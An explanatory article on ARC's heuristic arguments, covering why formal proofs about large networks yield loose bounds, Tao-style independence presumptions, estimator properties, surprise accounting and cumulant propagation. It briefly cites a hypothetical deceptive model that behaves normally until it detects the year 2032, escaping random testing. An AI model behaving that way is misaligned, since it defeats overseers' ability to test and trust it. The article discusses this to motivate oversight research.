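# ARC's heuristic arguments as an alternative to formal proofs about neural networks

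## Why does ARC think formal proofs about large neural networks are out of reach?

Heuristic arguments estimate what a neural network will do by reasoning from the numbers inside it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has developed them since 2022 as an alternative to formal proofs, which are machine-checkable chains of deductions that guarantee their conclusions. A heuristic argument gives a deductive estimate without a guarantee, and it assumes quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a relation. ARC accepts estimates because it doubts that anyone will ever prove much about large networks.

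ARC is a non-profit research organisation whose stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry. He previously ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, and the OpenAI Foundation has appointed him to its board. In *returning to arc*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was back as ARC's executive director and that Jacob Hilton was staying on as vice-president of research. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, worked out the original theory with his colleagues Christiano and Mark Xu.

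A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by large tables of numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them step by step to improve the network's scores. Because no one chooses the weights by hand, engineers can read every weight in a model and still not know why it answers as it does. Christiano calls GPT-5.6 "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic".

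Without a proof, developers can run the network on examples and count the failures. This works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly show no failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests run today would hardly ever contain that trigger, even though every input might contain it in 2032.

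A formal proof would cover inputs that nobody has tested. Usually, the prover chooses a way to score the network's answers and a range of inputs, then proves that the average score is at least some number. The guarantee's usefulness depends on those choices. A proof of 95% accuracy doesn't identify which inputs make up the other 5%, and someone has to define a good answer mathematically, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for honesty.

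One proposal for obtaining such proofs is code extraction, which means rewriting what a trained network has learned as ordinary program code and proving properties of the code. Programs have explicit steps and conditions, and computer scientists have been reasoning about them for decades. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this on a small scale. It replaces attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) with short programs in a GPT-2-sized model, and verifies the resulting circuit for closing quotation marks on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. To learn about the original network from the code, someone must also show that the two agree, which again requires a proof about a network.

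### The experiment ARC reasons from

ARC's case relies on one experiment, which ARC also funded. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

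The team then worked out how the networks do it. An attention step weights each number exponentially by its size, so a number gets about 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it. A copying step then passes the number with the most attention to the output. The team used this understanding to build 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which takes a network's weights and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute that guarantee.

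| Proof strategy | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, two parts of the network simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same two parts simplified more crudely | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The brute-force proof ignores the network's internal structure and tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. The cubic proof checks only certain simple sequences, with at most three distinct numbers in them, because the team could prove that a network that is right on these is also right on the more varied sequences made from the same numbers. The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through even all the triples of numbers by treating parts of the network separately and assuming the worst about how the parts combine.

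Going from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the arithmetic by a factor of four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step cuts the arithmetic by only a factor of sixteen and lowers the guarantee by twenty-five points. Gross and colleagues also found that, at a fixed proof length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that matched the human explanation more closely, so understanding a network does help produce better proofs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, released alongside the paper, emphasizes the shorter proofs in the table, whose guarantees are much weaker.

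### Why short proofs give loose guarantees

Each shortcut in a formal proof about a neural network replaces part of the network with a simpler approximation, which introduces a small error that the proof must bound. When errors from several parts combine and the prover doesn't know how they are related, the proof must assume they produce the largest possible total error.

Suppose 10,000 errors, each of size 0.001, add up in the network. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.1. A proof that cannot rule out that they all have the same sign must allow for a total of 10.

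Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in their tiny network. The table that governs attention contains one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table with that pattern does very little harm. But the table is itself a product of several smaller matrices, and multiplying them out takes the most computation. When the team instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst case for what was left out, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

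Depth makes errors harder to bound. Suppose one layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by at most a factor of K. The guaranteed limit on the error after that layer is then K times the limit before it, plus any new error that approximating the layer adds. If K is 2 in each of thirty layers, the proof must allow for an initial error growing by a factor of about a billion, even if errors fade in practice.

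ARC objects that a proof must deal with all these interactions "even when those interactions are incidental to the network's behavior". It gives the example of an image recognition network in which one neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that does the same. A researcher who sees the strong link between them will readily conclude that the first drives the second, but to prove it, they would have to rule out every other neuron that could be cancelling the signal.

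The natural reply is that better understanding would close the gap: once people know why the errors cancel, they can write the reason into the proof. Gross and colleagues took this seriously and were doubtful. They speculated that in many cases no short, humanly readable reason exists, and suggested relaxing the worst-case demand towards heuristic guarantees of ARC's kind. (ARC has since made an estimate for the same small transformer that lands much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do.)

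### What later work has achieved

Follow-up work has improved the method but has not overcome this obstacle. A 2025 study of networks that learned group operations, a family of algebraic tasks, found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee at the same proof length, but it still used a toy problem and a proof constructed by hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), on which Gross also worked, tries to reduce the manual work of writing proofs. It starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes a model's internal activity across many layers as a combination of features. In principle, one recipe could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. On a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the recipe gave a meaningful bound within a single multilayer perceptron layer (a matrix multiplication, a simple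 non-linear function, and another matrix multiplication). For the full model, the error terms were too large for the bound to be meaningful.

Other groups have proved weaker guarantees about larger models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved a bound on how far an interpretable replacement for a GPT-2 layer can differ from the original layer on inputs close to a given sentence. Retraining the replacement lowered the bound by about 90%, which suggests that some of the looseness comes from how people train these replacements. But they could prove for only two or three of the twenty most active features that the feature stays in the top twenty when an adversary rewords the sentence, and their verifiers do not yet scale to a full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also gives guarantees about attention that hold only in a bounded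 neighbourhood of one input.

*BlockCert* (2025) attempts a statement about a whole model, a version of TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights. Its theorem adds up the errors of the separate blocks, assuming that no block enlarges differences between inputs. The researchers could not prove this assumption for real transformers. They also measured the block errors on a set of test prompts, so the result has some of the weakness of testing.

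None of this provides a useful guarantee about how a whole language model behaves on all inputs. That is consistent with ARC's expectation, though two years of work by a few small teams is weak evidence about what is possible in the long run.

### Proving that there is nothing to find

Suppose the errors in a network cancel because they are unrelated. A proof that relies on this must also establish that they are unrelated, and mathematicians have long found such claims very hard to prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) write in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that an estimate needs to account only for the structure noticed so far, while a proof must rule out every other correlation or coincidence.

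ARC gives examples of simple statements that look true but have not been proved. The digits of π look random, with each digit appearing a tenth of the time, but a proof of this has long seemed out of reach. The Collatz conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will always reach 1. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 scramble their input so thoroughly that experts treat the output as random, also without proof. Christiano and colleagues add the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. All of these look true because there seems to be no pattern that would make them false.

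ARC drew up its list in 2024. Since then, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems and people relying heavily on them have solved dozens of open problems within months. The result most relevant to ARC's argument is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's Claude models in November 2026. As MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains, the hypothesis limits how far the count of primes can stray from a smooth formula. The permitted deviation up to a number x is little more than the square root of x, roughly what tossing a coin x times would produce. ARC had not listed the hypothesis, but it does say that the primes hide no large irregularity. Its proof is therefore evidence against taking "hard to prove a lack of structure" to mean "nobody will manage it".

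ARC's own examples remain unproved so far. For twin primes, the proven bound on the gap that separates infinitely many pairs of primes fell from 246 to 240, then 212, then 186 within days, with AI responsible for the last two steps, according to 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼* (2026). Proving the conjecture requires lowering the bound to 2. For Collatz, ProofAtlas lists a machine-checked argument that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, but it lists the full conjecture as open. The randomness of π's digits also appears to be unproved.

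In cryptography, by contrast, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page collects early December reports that unreleased Claude models found theoretical flaws in encryption methods. The reports don't mention any hash function. But a flaw of this kind is structure that experts had presumed absent, and no human or machine could have proved the absence of structure that exists.

### Hard to find, or too long to write

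AI helps find proofs that are short enough to write down but difficult to discover. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that independent experts had compiled it within hours, when nobody understood its steps. A guarantee about a network would not need to be readable either, as long as a machine could check it.

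Other true statements may have no proof of manageable length, in which case a better method of searching for proofs would not help. For a network with finitely many possible inputs, some proof always exists, because one can run the network on every input. The transformer studied by Gross and colleagues has 16.8 million possible inputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just a hundred pieces. It is an open question whether an enormously shorter proof could still give a useful bound.

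The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) observed that anyone can generate open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of π, and that most of them teach nothing, some because they are "too impossible" for known techniques. The famous conjectures that AI has settled are connected to theory built over generations. The claim that billions of particular weights do not happen to combine in a way that stops errors from cancelling may be more like Tao's digit of π. This is only an analogy, and trained networks do contain considerable structure, which AI could help to find and use to shorten proofs. AI could also write the separate proof that each model needs. But it cannot supply a short reason why errors cancel if no such reason exists.

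ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal", but this is a judgement that no one has proved. Proving it would be hard, since that means ruling out all the structure a short proof of a guarantee might exploit. The judgement could also be wrong. Quanta Magazine reported that on the day Alpöge's 17-million-line proof appeared, a 940-page human manuscript proposing a proof of a more general hypothesis came out at Stanford. If it holds up, the first proof found was far from the shortest. The loose bounds proved for networks so far could likewise be far from the best possible. A compact proof with a useful guarantee for a many-layered model trained on ordinary text would be strong evidence that ARC gave up on proofs too early.

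## How does a heuristic argument reach a conclusion without a proof?

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a statement long before anyone proves it. ARC wants to turn this informal reasoning into rules a computer can apply. Christiano and colleagues open their 2022 paper with the standard example, the twin prime conjecture, and ask how many pairs of primes (x, x + 2) there are up to a large number N.

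By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The number two above it is prime with about the same probability. Nobody knows how to calculate exactly how often both are prime, so the heuristic argument treats the two events as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives 1/ln²N. There should then be about N/ln²N pairs of twin primes up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N grows, so the best guess is that there are infinitely many twin primes.

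In a heuristic argument, the presumption of independence takes the place of a proof. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the default guess is that the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. Every other step is ordinary deduction. Christiano and colleagues credit the idea to Terence Tao, who called it the "basic heuristic" in a 2012 blog post. When some relation is already known, Tao's "advanced heuristic" is to account for it and then presume independence for whatever remains. ARC's contribution is the attempt to formalize these rules.

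### How an estimate changes

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) estimates the chance that k and k + 2 are both prime by first assuming independence, then correcting for divisibility. Between e¹⁰⁰ and e¹⁰¹, about one number in a hundred is prime, so independence gives a chance of 0.01%. But if k is prime then it is odd, so k + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 0.02%. A large prime k leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so 3 divides k + 2 half the time instead of the usual third, and the estimate falls to 0.015%. The corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes get smaller, and the estimate settles near 0.0132%.

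Other estimates turn out to be completely wrong. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Without this fact, the same reasoning again gives an estimate of N/ln²N for prime pairs (x, x + 1), and infinitely many such pairs "with probability 1". ARC calls heuristic arguments defeasible, meaning that a new argument can change their conclusions. Their probabilities account only for chance variation, such as a stretch of numbers containing no twin prime pairs, or three, when about one is expected. They don't account for overlooked relations, so even a probability of 1 can be wrong.

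Fermat's last theorem shows both the method's strength and this weakness. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, Christiano and colleagues start with a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%. Solutions are not independent, because multiplying one by a constant gives another, and accounting for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Two facts about how fourth powers are distributed then raise it to 1.7% and then 2.2%. Checking a modest number of further cases leaves about a 0.01% chance of a solution for any n above 3.

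For n = 3, however, the same method implies that a solution almost certainly exists, but there is none. The argument leaves out an algebraic identity that builds larger solutions out of smaller ones. Every large solution must arise this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Christiano and colleagues consider it unusual for a heuristic argument to be overturned like this. They give a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ as a case where the heuristic argument was right. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions, while the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988.

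ARC's researchers looked at a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no formal rules to guard against their own bias.

### The same reasoning in a circuit

A neural network is a long calculation, so ARC needs the presumption of independence to work for calculations as well as for primes. In a made-up example, a circuit receives three random bits a, b and c and computes XOR(OR(a, b), OR(b, c)). An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of them is. The problem is to find how often the circuit outputs 1.

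Each OR gate outputs 1 with probability 3/4. If the two gates were independent, they would differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. The heuristic argument corrects this estimate with a single observation, that both gates read b. When b is 1, both gates output 1, so the circuit outputs 0. When b is 0, the gates output a and c, which differ half the time. The revised estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is exactly right.

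Christiano and colleagues use a circuit that computes the same function with different gates. Presuming independence at every gate in this circuit gives an estimate of 30/64, nearly a half. The default estimate therefore depends on how the calculation is written, and removing the discrepancy requires an argument.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof checker is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Without a valid proof, it gives no indication of whether the statement is true. ARC wants a heuristic estimator to play the same role for heuristic arguments. The estimator would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and return a best guess of the quantity's value, even if the set is empty. It has to accept several arguments at once because one may raise the estimate and another lower it, whereas a single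 proof settles a question. Neither program has to find the proof or arguments itself.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each of the twenty digits could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a calculation showing that the first digit is 5, the estimator should return 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Given all twenty calculations, it should return the true total, 78.

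The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- For a fixed number, it returns that number.
- Its estimates add up: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- It respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from going below 0, whatever other arguments arrive.
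- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

Simple estimators fail even these modest demands. Suppose an estimator uses only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint. If A and B are two bits about which nobody can prove anything interesting, the product AB must lie between 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2. The same holds for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). For any values of A and B, exactly one of these four products is 1 and the rest are 0, so they sum to 1, but the four estimates sum to 2.

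The six properties don't exclude sampling, which ARC wants to exclude. Sampling means running a calculation on random inputs and averaging the results, and it would also fit the basic definition of a heuristic estimator. Christiano and colleagues concede that seeing a circuit output 1 on a thousand random inputs is more convincing than a heuristic argument that it usually outputs 1, because an overlooked relation can't undermine the sampled result. But sampling doesn't explain why the circuit outputs 1, so they want estimators that reason deductively from the structure of the calculation. In the square root example, an estimator of this kind that learns one digit changes its estimate for that digit and leaves the other nineteen at 4.5, whereas sampling treats the digits already seen as evidence about the rest. They could not define this distinction formally.

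### When valid arguments mislead

The list does not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, though that would be desirable. Suppose we know only that A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, so we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the correct proof has doubled the error. The estimate also gets worse in the square roots example, where the first correct digit moves it from 90 to 90.5 when the answer is 78.

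If people choose valid arguments without regard to which way they move the estimate, they can reach a wrong answer only through bad luck, but someone who wants to mislead can do it on purpose. In the earlier example, 10,000 errors of size 0.001 mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1. An adversary who calculates only the positive errors and presents each as an argument can push the estimate to about 5, which is badly wrong even though every argument is valid. Proofs don't have this weakness, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion whatever the motives of the person presenting it.

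Letting two opponents take turns presenting arguments can also fail, as Christiano and colleagues show. In their example, a third of the terms in an endless sum are +2 and the rest are −1, with later terms counting for less. The terms balance on average and the true total is finite. But each term revealed by the debater arguing for a high total adds 2 before weighting, while each of the opponent's terms subtracts only 1, so the estimate climbs forever. Proven limits on the answer don't guarantee convergence either. The same paper describes a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, but whose estimate an adversary can push back and forth between those two values indefinitely.

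Correcting for cherry-picked arguments would require reasoning about who chose them and why, but a heuristic estimator takes only the arguments as input. An estimate that a network is safe would then be only as trustworthy as the search for reasons it might not be. Christiano and colleagues think the problem is confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. If it affected arbitrary quantities, they write, it would "call into question the entire project". They hope it does not but have not proved it, and cherry-picking does serious damage when a quantity is a sum of many small errors that nearly cancel, as is common in neural networks.

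### Errors that nobody could have predicted

If you know that you will raise your estimate tomorrow, you should raise it today. The 2024 paper turns this into a further requirement for estimators, which Christiano and colleagues call the principle of unpredictable errors. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The principle then suggests that

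G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The estimator's present estimate should be its best guess at what it will estimate after seeing more arguments. Before anyone calculates the digit of √101, the estimator should expect its later estimate of the total to be 90, because it has no reason to think the estimate will rise or fall. Probability theory has a matching rule for averages, the law of iterated expectations, which gives the paper its title. A second condition, error orthogonality, requires the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated with any other estimate based on the same arguments or fewer. Otherwise, adding some multiple of the other estimate would improve the first.

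Both conditions are hard to use. An estimator could pass the first without reasoning well, by recognising questions about its own output and handling them as a special case. Checking either condition also requires working out what the estimator does when given its own code. The researchers therefore tried a version without self-reference, in which the estimator's errors must average zero over a specified collection of problems and be uncorrelated with a chosen set of predictors.

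This version is hard to compute. For one natural problem, estimating the average product of several normally distributed variables, the paper proves that finding the right weights for combining simple partial estimates is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Almost no computer scientist believes a fast program can do that. The paper conjectures that more sophisticated ways of combining the estimates are intractable too. It left ARC with a well-motivated principle but no satisfactory formal statement of it.

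### Does any estimator qualify?

No known estimator has all six properties. The closest candidate in the 2022 paper, cumulant propagation, carries averages and correlations through a calculation step by step. The only property it lacks is respect for proofs, since it can give a negative estimate for the average of a square, which cannot be negative.

Neyman found a fast algorithm for Boolean circuits (circuits of logic gates) whose estimates add up and respect proofs. It collects every linear constraint that the supplied proofs establish, then finds a set of estimates that satisfies them all. Many sets usually qualify, and the algorithm returns whichever one its solver happens to find. Choosing the centre of the permitted range removes this arbitrariness but creates another fault. With three circuits about which nothing is known, this version estimates 1/2 for each. If a fourth circuit is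 added that outputs 1 only when the other three all do, the estimates for the original three rise to 14/25, although nobody has learned anything about them.

Neyman also proved that some reasonable requirements for an estimator conflict. A circuit's probability of outputting 1 lies between 0 and 1, so any estimate of it should too. But no fast estimator can guarantee this while its estimates also add up and respect proofs, unless P = PP. That equality would again make it easy to count the solutions of logical formulas.

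The proof uses a family of formulas for which the average over all formulas and inputs is easy to prove. It gives the estimator that average, along with short proofs that any input violating a given clause makes the formula false. Because estimates add up, the estimates for the violating inputs must average 0, and since none can be negative, each must be exactly 0. The estimates for the remaining inputs cannot exceed 1, so they must all be exactly 1 to produce the correct overall average. The estimator is then right about every input, so it can count the solutions of any formula in the family. ARC must therefore tolerate some impossible probabilities until an argument corrects them, or give up one of the other two properties.

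Two of the six properties also remain informal, because nobody has precisely defined what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason to think that two quantities are related. Until someone does, nobody can prove that an estimator has all six. People can still make and check particular heuristic arguments, as number theorists do, but there is no general program that checks them.

### Measuring how much an argument explains

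ARC uses surprise accounting to compare how well different arguments explain a behaviour, even without a finished estimator. The method adds the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how many things in it happened to work out, to the surprise that remains in the behaviour once one accepts the explanation. Both are measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row carry ten.

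ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as one coin landing heads.

| Patterns noticed so far | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total (bits) |
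|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final gate could be an AND or an OR, so noticing which it is takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so 256 TRUE outputs carry 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106, bits of surprise.

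The pattern of NOT gates involves 15 matching pairs and takes 15 more bits to describe. It makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The resulting drop in surprise barely offsets the 15 bits. But describing the seven pairs of AND and OR gates takes only seven more bits, and it shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. The OR of a statement and its negation is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

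A proof guarantees its conclusion, whereas surprise accounting measures how much of the behaviour an argument has made unsurprising. Noticing that the final gate is an OR gate removes more than half the surprise, even though it proves nothing. Running all 256 inputs proves that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but this removes none of the surprise because each check works out for no apparent reason. The proofs about small transformers by Gross and colleagues had a length and a guaranteed accuracy but no common unit for trading one off against the other, which surprise accounting provides by counting both parts in bits.

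The total also gives a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. If a network has memorised a list of facts, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation unless someone finds another with a lower total. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

The bits are easy to count in this circuit because every pattern is a series of yes-or-no matches. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues had suggested a cruder score that penalized longer arguments, and admitted that they did not know a general way to measure how surprising an argument is. For neural networks, ARC proposes to start with a generic explanation with many adjustable numbers and train it alongside the network to minimize the total surprise.

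## How accurate are ARC's estimates on actual networks?

Gabriel Wu, a former ARC intern, estimated the accuracy of Gross and colleagues' small transformer more closely than their proofs did. With Hilton, he also studied small language models in *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025). They tried to estimate how often a model would output particular rare words, using too few runs to expect random sampling to produce one. Importance sampling favors inputs that are more likely to produce the rare word, then corrects the estimate for that bias. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of the distribution falls where the model would output the rare word. Both methods did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. This was a mixed result for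 ARC because activation extrapolation is closer to its way of reasoning.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC had no standard for when an estimate was good enough until 2025, when it decided that its estimates should compete with sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example where understanding a network would greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an alarm goes off only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate how often the alarm goes off. Someone who understood the network and knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

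Most networks are harder to analyze, so ARC's general conjecture is more modest. If you run a network on 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs and a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling in the same time, up to a constant factor, if the estimator receives suitable advice. The advice describes the network's structure, though not necessarily in a form people can read, and its length can be at most a constant times the number of weights.

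As stated so far, the principle is trivially true, because the advice could consist of the correct average. ARC's solution is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x, and to ask for the average over x for a randomly chosen c. The advice is too short to list the answer for every context, so it has to describe structure that helps with all of them. Write A(c) for the true average of the output in context c, V(c) for its variance, and G(c, ε) for the estimate. The principle then requires

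average over c of (G(c, ε) − A(c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of V(c),

in a time of O(1/ε²) runs of the network, meaning at most a constant times 1/ε² runs.

ARC illustrates the reasoning behind this with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that if the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must explain it, and the advice can include that explanation. For example, several gates might share an input. Or only ten of the bits might matter, and the circuit might happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case there is no deeper reason, so the estimator has to try the combinations. If it has time for only 512, it counts how many of those output 1 and assumes half of the rest do, which is only a little more accurate than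 sampling.

ARC had hoped to prove that a mechanistic estimate can always be at least slightly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimators for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model, used in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires a mechanistic estimate to do as well as sampling.

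### What "mechanistic" means

Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and the only available heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. The network is then run on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0 for n = 100, because only a hundred of the 2ⁿ inputs have been checked and there is no structural reason to expect the others to behave the same way.

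If the network outputs 1 on every input, this answer is about as wrong as it could be. ARC believes that there would then be a short explanation of why the network does so, and that the estimator should return 1 only after receiving that explanation. ARC is deliberately this strict because an estimator that extrapolated from tests would miss a model like Hilton's, which misbehaves only in 2032.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, though ARC admits this is not entirely correct. The matching sampling principle is therefore not yet a precise mathematical statement, and nobody can prove it in full until "mechanistic" is defined. Researchers can still prove or measure whether a particular algorithm is more accurate than sampling.

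### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's main mechanistic method is cumulant propagation, the candidate estimator from its 2022 paper. The method works out how the numbers in each layer would be distributed if the inputs were random, without running the network on any inputs.

Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much each neuron varies and how pairs of neurons vary together. Third- and higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution (the bell curve), so they measure departures from it.

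ARC studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate matrix multiplications with a non-linear function. Each input is a list of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so all the input's cumulants are known exactly. Matrix multiplications are easy to handle because if the numbers being multiplied have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the results have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, where W is the weight matrix. Higher-order cumulants follow a similar rule.

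The non-linear function is harder. ARC mostly uses ReLU, which makes a bell curve lopsided by replacing negative numbers with zero. The second-order version of the algorithm treats the numbers entering the function as jointly normal and calculates the means, variances and covariances of the results. If a neuron's number has mean 0 and variance 1, then after ReLU its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and its variance is about 0.34. A small covariance between two such neurons shrinks to roughly a quarter of its size. The algorithm passes these figures to the next matrix multiplication and repeats the process until it reaches the output, where it returns the mean.

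Versions that track higher-order cumulants also correct for the lopsidedness. The algorithm mostly treats the cumulants it doesn't track as zero, which is another use of the presumption of independence. Tracking more of them takes a lot of computation, since a layer of 256 neurons has 256³, or about 17 million, third-order cumulants.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) introduced two changes that made this method competitive with sampling. The first is a compressed way of storing the highest-order cumulants, which cuts the running time by roughly a factor of the width without changing the answer. The second is to calculate each neuron's variance more carefully than its covariances with other neurons. The covariances shrink as a network gets wider, so approximating them crudely adds little error, but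 the variances do not shrink. When the researchers removed this refinement and a related one, the error stopped falling with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

### Beating sampling on random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width. To reach a mean squared error of order ε² on a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorem describes how these times grow with width for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, and it requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². It also assumes that the non-linear function is a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, though the researchers believe they could extend the proof.

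The error in this theorem is an average over random choices of weights, so it guarantees nothing about any one network. At most one random network in a hundred can have a squared error more than a hundred times the average, but the theorem can't be used to identify those networks. The error formula for sampling holds for every network, including one designed to mislead, because the randomness comes from the inputs the tester draws.

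The researchers also tested the algorithm on random ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the right answer. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they had between a tenth and a hundredth of sampling's error. With eight, the version that needs the most computation, which tracks fourth-order cumulants, did worse than sampling.

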